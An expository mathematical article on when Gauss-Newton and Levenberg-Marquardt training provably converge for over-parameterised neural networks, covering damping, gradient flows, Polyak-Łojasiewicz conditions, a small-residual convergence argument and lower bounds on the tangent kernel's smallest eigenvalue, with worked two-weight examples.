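# Global convergence of Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt training for over-parameterised neural networks, and the assumptions it needs

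## Training as nonlinear least squares, and the two methods

The Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt methods are classical procedures for nonlinear least squares, the problem of choosing a model's parameters to minimise the sum of its squared errors on a data set. Both methods repeatedly linearise the model at the current parameters, solve the resulting linear least-squares problem, and update the parameters. For most of their history, people used them to fit curves with a few parameters to many measurements. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than data points and can fit every training target exactly. However, their squared error is not a convex function of the parameters, so training could stop at a point where the error is still large. Research on the global convergence of the two methods aims to find assumptions that rule this out.

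### The training problem

The training data are n inputs xᵢ, each with a single target number yᵢ. The network's output f(w, xᵢ) depends on a vector w of p weights. The residual r(w) is the vector of the n differences f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ. Training with squared error means minimising the loss ½‖r(w)‖², where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when r(w) = 0, which is a system of n equations in p unknowns. A weight vector that solves this system is called an interpolating solution.

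A network is over-parameterised when p exceeds n and the network has enough capacity to fit the training data exactly. Having p > n is not enough, because no network can fit two data points that share an input but have different targets. Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023), in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, make the capacity requirement precise for networks with one hidden layer. They form an n×n matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average, over the hidden units, of the product of a unit's activations at xᵢ and xⱼ. If this matrix is invertible at the starting weights, the network can fit the data by adjusting only its output weights. In the classical situation, n exceeds p. For example, Hoang (2026), in *Subspace Levenberg–Marquardt Algorithms in Training Neural Networks*, fitted a damped oscillation to 40,000 noisy points with a network of about 3,000 weights,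 which cannot be expected to fit every point exactly.

### The Gauss-Newton step

Let J be the Jacobian, the n×p matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the p weights. If the weights change by a small step s, the residual changes to approximately r + Js. The Gauss-Newton method treats this approximation as exact and picks s to minimise ‖r + Js‖². Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

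JᵀJ s = −Jᵀr.

With fewer weights than data points, JᵀJ normally has an inverse and the equation has one solution. With p greater than n it never does: JᵀJ is a p×p matrix of rank at most n, and infinitely many steps solve the equation. Suppose, though, that J has full row rank, meaning that the n×n matrix JJᵀ is invertible. Then some steps cancel the linearised residual completely, and the Gauss-Newton step is the shortest of them:

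s = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

Multiplying by J confirms that Js = −r. Any other step that cancels the linearised residual differs from s by a vector z with Jz = 0. Because s has the form Jᵀa, z is perpendicular to it, so adding z makes the step longer. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, derived the same formula by solving, at each iteration, the regression problem that the linearised network defines.

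The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ, where the sum is over the data points. Gauss-Newton keeps only JᵀJ. The dropped terms vanish at an interpolating solution because each residual rᵢ is zero there, which is part of why the approximation suits over-parameterised networks, but they can be large far from a solution.

### Damping, and a smaller linear system

The linear approximation holds only near the current weights, and nothing in the Gauss-Newton step keeps it near. Kenneth Levenberg had met the difficulty in engineering problems, where the increments could be "so large in absolute value as to invalidate the approximations". The remedy that Levenberg (1944) proposed in *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares* was to charge for the length of the step as well, by minimising

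‖r + Js‖² + λ‖s‖²

with a positive number λ, the damping. Setting the derivative to zero now gives (JᵀJ + λI)s = −Jᵀr, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λI makes the matrix on the left invertible whatever the shape of J, so there is exactly one Levenberg-Marquardt step,

s = −(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀr.

When λ is very large, the damped step is close to −(1/λ)Jᵀr, a short step down the gradient of the loss, Jᵀr. When λ is close to zero, it approaches the Gauss-Newton step. Levenberg also proved that, wherever the gradient is not zero, enough damping produces a step that lowers the true squared residual as well as the linearised one. This is because the true squared residual after the step, as a function of 1/λ, has slope −2‖Jᵀr‖² at 1/λ = 0, which is negative unless the gradient is zero.

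The damped step also minimises ‖r + Js‖ among steps s of limited (suitably scaled) length, which is how Moré (1977) derived it in *The Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm*. The bound on the length determines λ. Moré's algorithm computes the ratio of the actual reduction in squared error to the reduction predicted by the linear model. It rejects the step if this ratio is 0.0001 or less, and tightens the bound whenever the ratio is low. Simpler schemes adjust λ directly. Hoang, for example, halves it after a successful step and multiplies it by five after a failed one.

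As it stands the formula asks for the solution of a p×p system, and a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. A short piece of algebra removes the obstacle. Multiply out both sides and

(JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ = JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI),

where the identity matrix on the left is p×p and the one on the right is n×n. Multiplying by the inverse of JᵀJ + λI on the left and of JJᵀ + λI on the right gives

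(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The Levenberg-Marquardt step is therefore s = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r, and computing it requires solving a linear system with one equation per data point. Wang, Barthélemy and Taylor (2026), in *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning*, used a version of this identity to take exact steps on a network with just over a billion weights.

More importantly for the theory, the identity also shows what happens as λ goes to zero. When p exceeds n, the left-hand side is undefined at λ = 0 because JᵀJ has no inverse, but the right-hand side tends to Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ as long as J has full row rank, which gives the Gauss-Newton step. Over-parameterised problems therefore need damping only in the p×p form, although the need is often stated without that qualification. *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*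 (2024), for example, introduces damping because JᵀJ is singular. In the n×n form, the undamped method is well defined as long as JJᵀ stays invertible, and much of the convergence theory consists of showing that it does.

For squared error, natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix of the model's predictions, gives the same step as Gauss-Newton. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, note that the Fisher matrix is then JᵀJ/n and that its generalised inverse yields the Gauss-Newton step Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r times a step size, so their theorems also apply to Gauss-Newton.

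Levenberg, who worked at the Frankford Arsenal, called the method "damped least squares"; Donald Marquardt rediscovered it in 1963. Levenberg's note already contains both the version that uses λI and the one that replaces it with λ times the diagonal of JᵀJ, and reports that the diagonal version had worked well. Some authors nevertheless credit the diagonal version to Marquardt, and Wang and colleagues complain that people confuse the two versions. Kollias and Anastassiou (1988), in *Adaptive training of multilayer neural networks using a least squares estimation technique*, trained networks with a modified form of the method. Later work on networks usually cites Hagan and Menhaj (1994), *Training feedforward networks with the Marquardt algorithm*, which found the method much more efficient than two gradient-based methods on networks of up to a few hundred weights.

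### Gradient descent and the flows

Both methods are usually compared with gradient descent, which moves the weights by −ηJᵀr for a small step size η. Proofs often replace all three methods with their continuous-time dynamics, or flows, which are the differential equations obtained as the step size goes to zero. A flow cannot overshoot, so it separates the geometry of the problem from the errors of taking finite steps. The residual changes at the rate J·dw/dt, so each flow of the weights also determines how the outputs change. That change depends on the n×n matrix K = JJᵀ, called the tangent kernel.

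| Method | Flow of the weights | Motion of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | dw/dt = −Jᵀr | dr/dt = −Kr |
| Gauss-Newton | dw/dt = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r | dr/dt = −r |
| Levenberg-Marquardt | dw/dt = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r | dr/dt = −K(K + λI)⁻¹r |

Under the Gauss-Newton flow, the kernel cancels and every component of the residual shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ for as long as the flow exists. The full Gauss-Newton step is an explicit Euler step of this flow with step size 1.

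### The smallest example

For a network with two weights, f(v, u) = vu, and one data point with target 2, the residual is r = vu − 2 and the Jacobian is J = (u, v), with n = 1 and p = 2. The interpolating solutions form the hyperbola vu = 2. The loss is not convex, because it is zero at (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2) but 2 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

At the starting weights (1, 1), r = −1, J = (1, 1) and JJᵀ = 2. The Gauss-Newton step is −(1, 1)·(−1)/2 = (0.5, 0.5), which takes both weights to 1.5. The linearised residual there is zero, but the true residual is 1.5² − 2 = 0.25. The difference is the product of the two increments, 0.5 × 0.5, the only term that linearising a product leaves out. The next step changes each weight by −0.0833, to 1.4167, and leaves a residual of 0.0833² = 0.0069. From (1, 1), a Levenberg-Marquardt step with λ = 1 divides by JJᵀ + λ = 3 instead of 2, so it moves each weight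 by 1/3. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves each weight by 0.1 from the same start.

| Method | Each weight after one step | Residual | Each weight after two steps | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.4167 | 0.0069 |
| Levenberg-Marquardt, λ = 1 | 1.3333 | −0.2222 | 1.3984 | −0.0446 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.79 | 1.1869 | −0.5913 |

The damped method is slightly ahead after one step because Gauss-Newton overshoots a little here. The damped method falls behind on the next step because λ is still 1, whereas a practical scheme would have lowered it.

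From (0.1, 0.1), Gauss-Newton overshoots badly. The Jacobian is now (0.1, 0.1), so JJᵀ is only 0.02 and the step is 9.95 in each weight. Both weights land on 10.05, and the residual goes from −1.99 to about 99. Moré's ratio of achieved to predicted reduction would be roughly −2,500, so the algorithm would reject the step. With λ = 1, the weights move to 0.295 and the residual shrinks modestly, to −1.91. Undamped Gauss-Newton does recover in this example, though larger networks have no such guarantee. When the two weights are equal, each step replaces their common value w with the average of w and 2/w, which is the ancient rule for computing √2. Six more steps bring the weights back to 1.4142.

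### Three results under one name

Papers on these methods use "global convergence" for three different claims, and the two-weight network is enough to tell them apart.

In the optimisation literature, "global convergence" usually means convergence from any starting point to a stationary point, where the gradient Jᵀr is zero. Moré proved a theorem of this type for the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm: if the Jacobian is uniformly continuous, the gradient tends to zero from every starting point. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's width or number of parameters. Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that undamped Gauss-Newton has no such guarantee. "Global" refers to the choice of starting point, and the limit may be a poor solution. If the example starts at (1, −1), the residual is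 −3, and one Levenberg-Marquardt step with λ = 1 lands exactly on (0, 0). The residual there is −2, which is smaller in magnitude, so Moré's test accepts the step. But J is zero at the origin, so every later step is zero and training stops with the loss at 2. This is consistent with the theorem, although the network has not fitted its one data point. Undamped Gauss-Newton also fails to fit the point from this start. It goes to (−0.5, 0.5), then to (1.75, −1.75), and keeps jumping along the line u = −v, which contains no interpolating solution.

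Machine-learning theorists more often use "global convergence" to mean convergence to zero loss, a global minimum, from a suitable random start. Zhang and colleagues proved such a result for networks with one hidden layer, with probability close to one over the draw of the initial weights, provided the number of hidden units is large enough relative to the number of data points. Cai and colleagues independently proved one for a similar class of networks. These proofs do not cover arbitrary starts. They require the weights to begin close to an interpolating solution, relative to how fast the Jacobian can change, and they show that the weights stay close to their initial values.

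Some papers prove global convergence in the limit of infinite width. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, proved that the outputs of the limiting network converge exponentially fast to the targets. They also showed that, with high probability, the training of a finite network stays close to the limit over a fixed number of steps. Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, extended the approach to the regularised Gauss-Newton method for physics-informed networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by minimising the violation of that equation. They proved that the limiting residual vanishes, but did not establish a single exponential rate for the whole residual. Both papers take the width to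 infinity before the training time, so neither proves that a given finite network reaches zero loss if it trains for long enough.

Arbel and colleagues begin with a third kind of conditional claim, that if the Gauss-Newton flow exists for all time, the loss goes to zero exponentially. The rate follows directly from dr/dt = −r, so the difficulty is in showing that the flow exists for all time. In the example, the flow from (1, −1) moves along u = −v with residual −3e⁻ᵗ. At time ln 1.5, about 0.41, the residual is −2 and the weights reach the origin. J is zero there, and the velocity, which involves dividing by JJᵀ, grows without bound as the weights approach it. The flow ends at that time, which is called finite-time breakdown. A theorem that assumes this doesn't happen assumes most of what one would like to know, so the second half of their analysis gives a condition on the initial weights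 that prevents it.

A constant positive λ would also prevent breakdown, since JJᵀ + λI always has an inverse, but training would still fail. From (1, −1) the Levenberg-Marquardt flow exists for all time and slowly approaches the origin, where the residual is −2. Arbel and colleagues instead allow damping proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of K. This damping goes to zero as J loses rank, so it preserves the exponential rate but does not prevent the breakdown. In the two-weight network, the flows have this problem only when they start on the line u = −v, which a random start misses with probability one. For a real network, a proof must show that J keeps full row rank along the whole path.

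## Jacobian singular values and the basic convergence argument

Whether the Jacobian J keeps full row rank depends on how far the weights move and how much J changes along the way. The estimates of both depend on the smallest singular value of J, which also determines how quickly gradient descent reduces the slowest-decaying part of the error.

### How the residual moves

The residual obeys dr/dt = −Kr under the gradient descent flow, dr/dt = −r under Gauss-Newton and dr/dt = −K(K + λI)⁻¹r under Levenberg-Marquardt. K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the residual splits into n perpendicular components, one along each eigenvector of K. If K stays constant, as it does for a linear model, the components evolve separately. A component with eigenvalue κ shrinks exponentially, at rate κ under gradient descent, 1 under Gauss-Newton and κ/(κ + λ) under Levenberg-Marquardt. With λ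 = 0.01 the rates are:

| Eigenvalue κ | Gradient descent | Gauss-Newton | Levenberg-Marquardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |

The spread within a column matters more than the absolute numbers, because multiplying the loss by a constant would speed up the gradient flow by the same constant. For gradient descent the spread is a factor of 10,000, so the slowest component needs many steps. The step size must stay below 2/10 = 0.2, or the κ = 10 component grows. At that limit, the κ = 0.001 component loses 0.02 per cent per step and needs about 34,500 steps to shrink a thousandfold. A full Levenberg-Marquardt step multiplies each component by λ/(κ + λ), which is 0.909 for the slowest one, so the same reduction takes 73 steps. On a linear model, a full Gauss-Newton step removes every component at once.

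Damping slows only the components whose eigenvalues are small compared with λ. If λ never exceeds the smallest eigenvalue of K, every component converges at a rate of at least ½. *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* chooses the damping based on the smallest eigenvalue, as Arbel and colleagues do, and its convergence rate does not get worse when the kernel is badly conditioned.

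In a real network, K changes during training and the components of the residual mix, but under gradient descent the residual still satisfies ½·d‖r‖²/dt = −rᵀKr ≤ −σ²‖r‖², where σ is the smallest singular value of Jᵀ and σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If σ stays above a positive constant, the loss decays exponentially.

### Row rank and column rank

Two quantities are called the "smallest singular value of the Jacobian". The first is the smallest length of Jv over unit vectors v with p entries, and it is positive when J has full column rank. The second is σ, the smallest length of Jᵀu over unit vectors u with n entries, and it is positive when J has full row rank. They are equal when J is square, but the first is always zero when J has more columns than rows.

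Classical theory relies on J having full column rank. At an interpolating solution the Hessian of the loss is JᵀJ, which is then positive definite, so the loss is convex near the solution and the solution is isolated. When p exceeds n, J cannot have full column rank, because at least p − n independent directions v satisfy Jv = 0. Near a solution where J has full row rank, the other solutions form a surface of dimension p − n, like the hyperbola vu = 2 in the two-weight network.

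Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that the loss is then generally not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution, however small. On the hyperbola, the coordinates of the midpoint of two solutions (a, 2/a) and (b, 2/b) multiply to (a + b)²/(2ab), which is greater than 2 whenever a and b are different positive numbers. The loss is therefore zero at both ends of the segment and positive at the midpoint, even if a and b are very close.

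The convergence argument cannot rely on convexity, so it relies on J having full row rank. In that case Jᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero, so the gradient Jᵀr vanishes only where r = 0. Every stationary point at which J has full row rank is therefore an interpolating solution. Zhang and colleagues make full row rank their first condition for convergence. It requires at least as many parameters as data points, although their paper states this inequality backwards.

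### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The rank condition has a quantitative form. Since ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖, the loss ℓ = ½‖r‖² satisfies

‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2σ²ℓ.

This is an instance of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇ℓ‖², so the inequality gives exponential decay without convexity. Liu and colleagues use a variant called PL*, which replaces the minimum loss with zero and has to hold only on a chosen set of weights. For squared error, a constant μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of K is enough.

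PL* compares the loss with zero rather than with its minimum, so the existence of a solution follows from the condition. If PL* holds with constant μ in a ball of radius of order 1/μ, the ball contains an interpolating solution, and gradient descent from the centre converges to one exponentially fast. Liu and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy PL* around their random starting weights, because the smallest eigenvalue of K changes by only O(1/√m) over a fixed ball when the width is m. This argument fails for under-parameterised models, because K is then an n×n matrix of rank at most p < n and its smallest eigenvalue is zero. For models that can nearly fit the data, Liu and colleagues propose a weaker condition that has to hold only while the loss is above a threshold, and it guarantees only approximate convergence.

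Counting parameters suggests that the set of weights where K is singular has codimension p − n + 1, and so dimension n − 1. For the two-weight network this dimension is 0, and the set is indeed the single point (0, 0). Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, obtains a similar result for a broad family of networks that includes some transformers. At almost all weights, an inequality of Polyak-Łojasiewicz type holds with a constant that depends on the weights, and every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum.

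Training can still converge to a set of measure zero. Consider a model with weights u and v, output s − s² where s = u² + v², and one data point with target −1. The residual is 1 + s − s², which is zero on a circle of radius about 1.27. The Jacobian is (1 − 2s)(2u, 2v), which is zero only at the origin and on the circle s = ½, a set with no area. Yet from every start with s < ½, gradient flow moves inwards and converges to the origin, where the residual is 1, while the Gauss-Newton flow reaches the origin in finite time and breaks down. Proofs of convergence to zero loss therefore need a positive lower bound on σ along the whole path, since it is not enough for σ to be positive at almost every point.

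### The argument that the later theorems share

Suppose that the Jacobian is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that ‖J(w) − J(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖, where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. Let r₀ and σ₀ be the residual and the value of σ at the starting weights w₀. The small-residual condition is

‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀²/(4L).

Under this condition the Gauss-Newton flow exists for all time and converges to an interpolating solution. The proof has four steps.

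1. The squared speed of the weights is ‖Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r‖² = rᵀK⁻¹r, which is at most ‖r‖²/σ². The speed is therefore at most ‖r‖/σ.
2. Since dr/dt = −r, the residual at time t has length e⁻ᵗ‖r₀‖. While σ ≥ σ₀/2, the speed is at most 2e⁻ᵗ‖r₀‖/σ₀. Integrating over time, the path is shorter than 2‖r₀‖/σ₀.
3. Changing a matrix by E changes each singular value by at most ‖E‖. At distance x from the start, σ is therefore at least σ₀ − Lx.
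4. Suppose that σ did fall to σ₀/2, and consider the first time at which this happened. Up to that time the weights have travelled less than 2‖r₀‖/σ₀, which by the small-residual condition is at most σ₀/(2L). By step 3, σ is still greater than σ₀/2, a contradiction.

So σ never falls below σ₀/2, the velocity stays finite, and the flow exists for all time. The path has finite length, so the weights converge, and the residual at the limit is zero. This proves that an interpolating solution exists within 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ of the start, without assuming one in advance. The Lipschitz bound only needs to hold within σ₀/(2L) of the start.

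In the two-weight network, J = (u, v), so L = 1 and σ² = u² + v². Starting from (1.2, 1.2), the residual has size 0.56, which is below σ₀²/4 = 0.72, so the theorem applies. Starting from (1, 1), the residual has size 1 and σ₀²/4 is 0.5, so the theorem does not apply, although Gauss-Newton converges easily. Starting from (1, −1), the residual has size 3 and σ₀²/4 is again 0.5, so the theorem does not apply, and the flow breaks down.

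The constant 4 can be improved to 2. If x is the length of the path so far, the speed is at most ‖r‖/(σ₀ − Lx), and integrating this inequality gives σ₀x − Lx²/2 ≤ ‖r₀‖. The left side increases to σ₀²/(2L) at x = σ₀/L. If ‖r₀‖ < σ₀²/(2L), the path therefore stays shorter than σ₀/L, and σ stays positive. The factor ½ in this condition cannot be increased. If the two-weight network starts at (a, −a) with a tiny positive target y, the residual has size a² + y and σ₀²/(2L) equals a². The start misses the condition only by y, but the flow still reaches the origin and breaks down.

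Step 4 is easy to overlook in an informal proof, because the path bound and the singular value bound rely on each other. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) formalises the corresponding argument for gradient flow on networks with one hidden layer in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step checks. The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on the movement of the weights. The final version proves this bound, and also proves that the flow exists and is unique.

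Many proofs track the eigenvalues of K instead of the singular values of J, which limits the change in J more strictly. The change in K can be as large as the change in J multiplied by ‖J‖ + ‖J₀‖, where J₀ is the initial Jacobian. To keep the smallest eigenvalue of K above half its initial value, these proofs can let J change by only about σ₀²/(4‖J‖), whereas step 3 allows about 0.29σ₀. The difference is large when the largest singular value of J is much larger than the smallest. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) tracks the Jacobian directly for this reason and obtains a weaker width requirement for gradient descent on physics-informed networks.

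### Gradient descent and damping obey the same bound

Gauss-Newton's advantage over gradient flow does not include a larger set of safe starting points. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖ and ‖r‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Because ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖, this rate is at least σ times the speed. Each unit of distance therefore reduces ‖r‖ by at least σ, and while σ ≥ σ₀/2 the total path is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ₀, as before. Steps 3 and 4 then apply unchanged. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, states a convergence theorem for gradient flow under the same small-residual condition.

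Levenberg-Marquardt also reduces the residual by at least σ for each unit of distance the weights move, whatever the damping λ. For each eigenvalue κ of K, let a = κ/(κ + λ), and let q be the average of a, weighted by the share of ‖r‖² along each eigenvector. Then ‖r‖ falls at the rate q‖r‖. The squared speed of the weights is ‖r‖² times the weighted average of a(1 − a)/λ, which is at most q(1 − q)/λ. Every κ is at least σ², so q ≥ σ²/(σ² + λ), which rearranges to (1 − q)/λ ≤ q/σ². The speed is therefore at most q‖r‖/σ, and the ratio of the residual's rate of decrease to the speed is at least σ. Heavier damping therefore slows convergence but does not shrink the guaranteed region. *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective* derives the small-residual condition only for constant damping of at most a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start.

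Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved the path bound for gradient descent with finite steps. If the singular values of J lie between α and β in a ball around the start, and J varies smoothly enough, the total path is at most 4‖r₀‖/α. With smaller steps, the weights stay within ‖r₀‖/α of the start. They also showed that any interpolating solution in the region is at least ‖r₀‖/β from the start. The guaranteed convergence is slow when α is much smaller than β. The theorem allows a step size of at most 1/(2β²), and the squared residual then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − α²/(4β²) per step. With β² = 10 and α² = 0.001, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0025 per cent per step.

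Gauss-Newton therefore converges faster than gradient descent, but its convergence guarantee does not cover a larger region. A small σ₀ slows the decay under gradient descent and tightens the requirement on ‖r₀‖, and Gauss-Newton removes only the first of these effects.

### Full Gauss-Newton steps

The flow has no overshoot, so the argument needs one more estimate before it covers the method as people use it. A Gauss-Newton step s cancels the linearised residual, and what remains is the linearisation error. For a Jacobian with Lipschitz constant L, that error is at most L‖s‖²/2. The step itself has length at most ‖r‖/σ, so the new residual r₊ satisfies

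‖r₊‖ ≤ L‖r‖²/(2σ²).

In the two-weight network, this bound is exact whenever the two weights are equal. It gives the residuals of 0.25 and 0.0069 after the first two steps from (1, 1), and the overshoot to a residual of 99 from (0.1, 0.1), where σ² is only 0.02.

Each step multiplies the residual by at most h/2, where h = L‖r‖/σ². The small-residual condition sets h ≤ ¼ at the start, so the first step reduces the residual at least eightfold and moves the weights by at most σ₀/(4L), which keeps σ at or above ¾σ₀. After that step h is at most 1/18, so the next step reduces the residual at least 36-fold. The steps shrink so quickly that σ never falls below 0.7σ₀. The small-residual condition used for the flow therefore also guarantees that full, undamped steps converge, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. The Newton-Kantorovich theorem, a classical result on Newton's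 method, has a condition of the same form, h ≤ ½.

Zhang and colleagues use a related condition that does not require a Lipschitz Jacobian, so it can cover ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump. The condition requires J to stay within Cσ₀/3 of its initial value, for some C below ½, at all points within a distance 3‖r₀‖/σ₀ of the start. The squared residual is then multiplied by at most 1 − η per step, for step sizes η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)². If J is Lipschitz, their condition holds whenever ‖r₀‖ ≤ Cσ₀²/(9L), which is at least four and a half times stricter than the small-residual condition. The guaranteed convergence is linear instead of quadratic.

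### Ways to meet the condition

The argument now depends on making L‖r₀‖/σ₀² small. Rescaling all the weights does not change this ratio, because it multiplies L and σ₀² by the same factor, and neither does multiplying both the outputs and the targets by a constant. More data typically increases the ratio. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that extra samples cannot raise the smallest singular value, while ‖r₀‖ typically grows like √n.

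The best-known way to satisfy the condition is to widen the network. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, outputs scaled by 1/√m and fixed output weights of ±1, *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective* computes L = (c/√m)·(Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴)^½, where c bounds the second derivative of the activation. Each weight vector affects the output only through its own unit, so the curvature contributed by any one unit shrinks as the width grows. The kernel K does not shrink, because it is a sum over all the units. With inputs of norm 1, L is c√(n/m), so a large enough m satisfies the condition for any data set on which σ₀ has a positive limit as m grows.

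This depends on measuring distances in weight space with the Euclidean norm. Zhu found that if every weight can move by a fixed amount, the second derivative of a similar network grows like the square root of the width instead of shrinking.

A second remedy is to multiply the network's output by a constant α and leave the targets alone. This multiplies σ₀² by α² and L by α, so the ratio falls by a factor of α provided that ‖r₀‖ does not grow. If the initial outputs are random and non-zero, α magnifies them too, so ‖r₀‖ grows and the ratio levels off for large α. The usual solution is to make the initial output zero. Zhu does this by pairing each hidden unit with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so r₀ = −y, where y is the vector of targets. In principle, any network whose Jacobian has full row rank at such a start can then meet the condition, however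 narrow it is. The drawback, as the survey *Deep learning* shows, is that the trained network differs from its linearisation by only O(1/α). Making α small has the opposite effect. Under mean-field scaling, the argument gives no guarantee and the hidden weights move appreciably even at infinite width.

The third remedy is to start from better weights. The argument does not require w₀ to be the random initial weights, so another method can train the network first, until the condition holds. In the two-weight network, the ratio is ½ at (1, 1), too large for the theorem, but one Gauss-Newton step reduces it to 0.056. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They add random noise to gradient flow, then switch the noise off. With positive probability, the loss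 is then low enough and the kernel well enough conditioned for ordinary gradient flow to reach zero loss. The weights do not have to stay near their initial values while the noise is on.

### Lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue

All three remedies require σ₀ to be positive. K has rank at most p, so the number of parameters p must be at least n. The inputs must also be distinct, because two identical inputs give J two identical rows, which makes K singular for every network. Two nearly identical inputs make the smallest eigenvalue of K small.

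For networks with analytic activations, such as tanh, it is easy to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive at almost every weight vector. The determinant of K is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or non-zero outside a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to find one weight vector at which the Jacobian has full row rank. However, the convergence argument uses the size of the eigenvalue, which this result does not bound.

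According to *Deep learning*, a network with one hidden layer of m units and d-dimensional Gaussian inputs has a well-conditioned kernel once md, the number of hidden weights, is at least a constant times n log n, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. This is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum number of hidden weights, n. In the same setting, *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least an explicit constant, determined by the activation function, minus a term that vanishes as d grows.

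Results for deep networks took longer to obtain. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) finds the exact order of the eigenvalue for ReLU networks by comparing K with its infinite-width limit, but this comparison needs on the order of n⁴ units in every hidden layer. Later arguments worked directly with finite networks and needed only one layer with about n units. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, reduced the required width to about √n units, so that the number of weights between the last two hidden layers is about n, up to logarithmic factors.

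Bombari and colleagues write K as a sum of matrices, one for each layer of weights, none of which has a negative eigenvalue. Dropping all but one can only lower the smallest eigenvalue, so a lower bound for the matrix from the weights between the last two hidden layers also holds for K. For fixed weights and independent data, the rows of that part of the Jacobian are independent random vectors, so they subtract the means of these rows and apply random matrix theory. This gives a lower bound proportional to the product of the last two hidden widths. In experiments on three-layer sigmoid networks whose hidden widths equalled the input dimension d, the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with d², as the theorem predicts. The result assumes smooth activations, layer widths that do not grow by more than a constant factor with depth, and random data that behave roughly like Gaussian vectors.

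High-dimensional random data are a favourable case. For n points spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective* reports that the smallest eigenvalue lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to constants and logarithms. With 10,000 points in 101 dimensions, these expressions are 0.69 and 0.83. In three dimensions they are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, because many points have close neighbours. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) assumes neither random data nor high dimension. It bounds the eigenvalue for ReLU networks in terms of how close the inputs come to lying on a common line, and the bounds hold with high probability even if d stays fixed while n grows.

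The newest bound, by Tsipory and colleagues, covers deep networks with smooth activations under both the standard and the 1/√m scalings. Once the width m is of order n, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the separation of the data, the probability of a badly conditioned kernel is exponentially small in m. An earlier bound of the same type gave a failure probability of about 1/m. Tsipory and colleagues need the stronger guarantee because the weights in their analysis leave the neighbourhood of their initial values, and the inequality they use to extend properties of the random initial weights to later times works only if failures are very rare.

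Guaranteeing a well-conditioned kernel at the start of training requires much less width than guaranteeing that it stays well-conditioned. Zhu estimates that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel for 16 random points in 8 dimensions is between 0.048 and 0.066. With these values, the formally verified theorem requires a width of about 2 × 10⁸ to ensure that the initial kernel is close enough to its limit, but at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to ensure that the kernel stays well-conditioned during training.

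## Local convergence theory from inverse problems

The small-residual condition cannot hold when σ is zero, and such problems are common in physics and engineering. Mathematicians who study them have built a separate convergence theory for Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt, with different assumptions about the starting point and the shape of the solution set.

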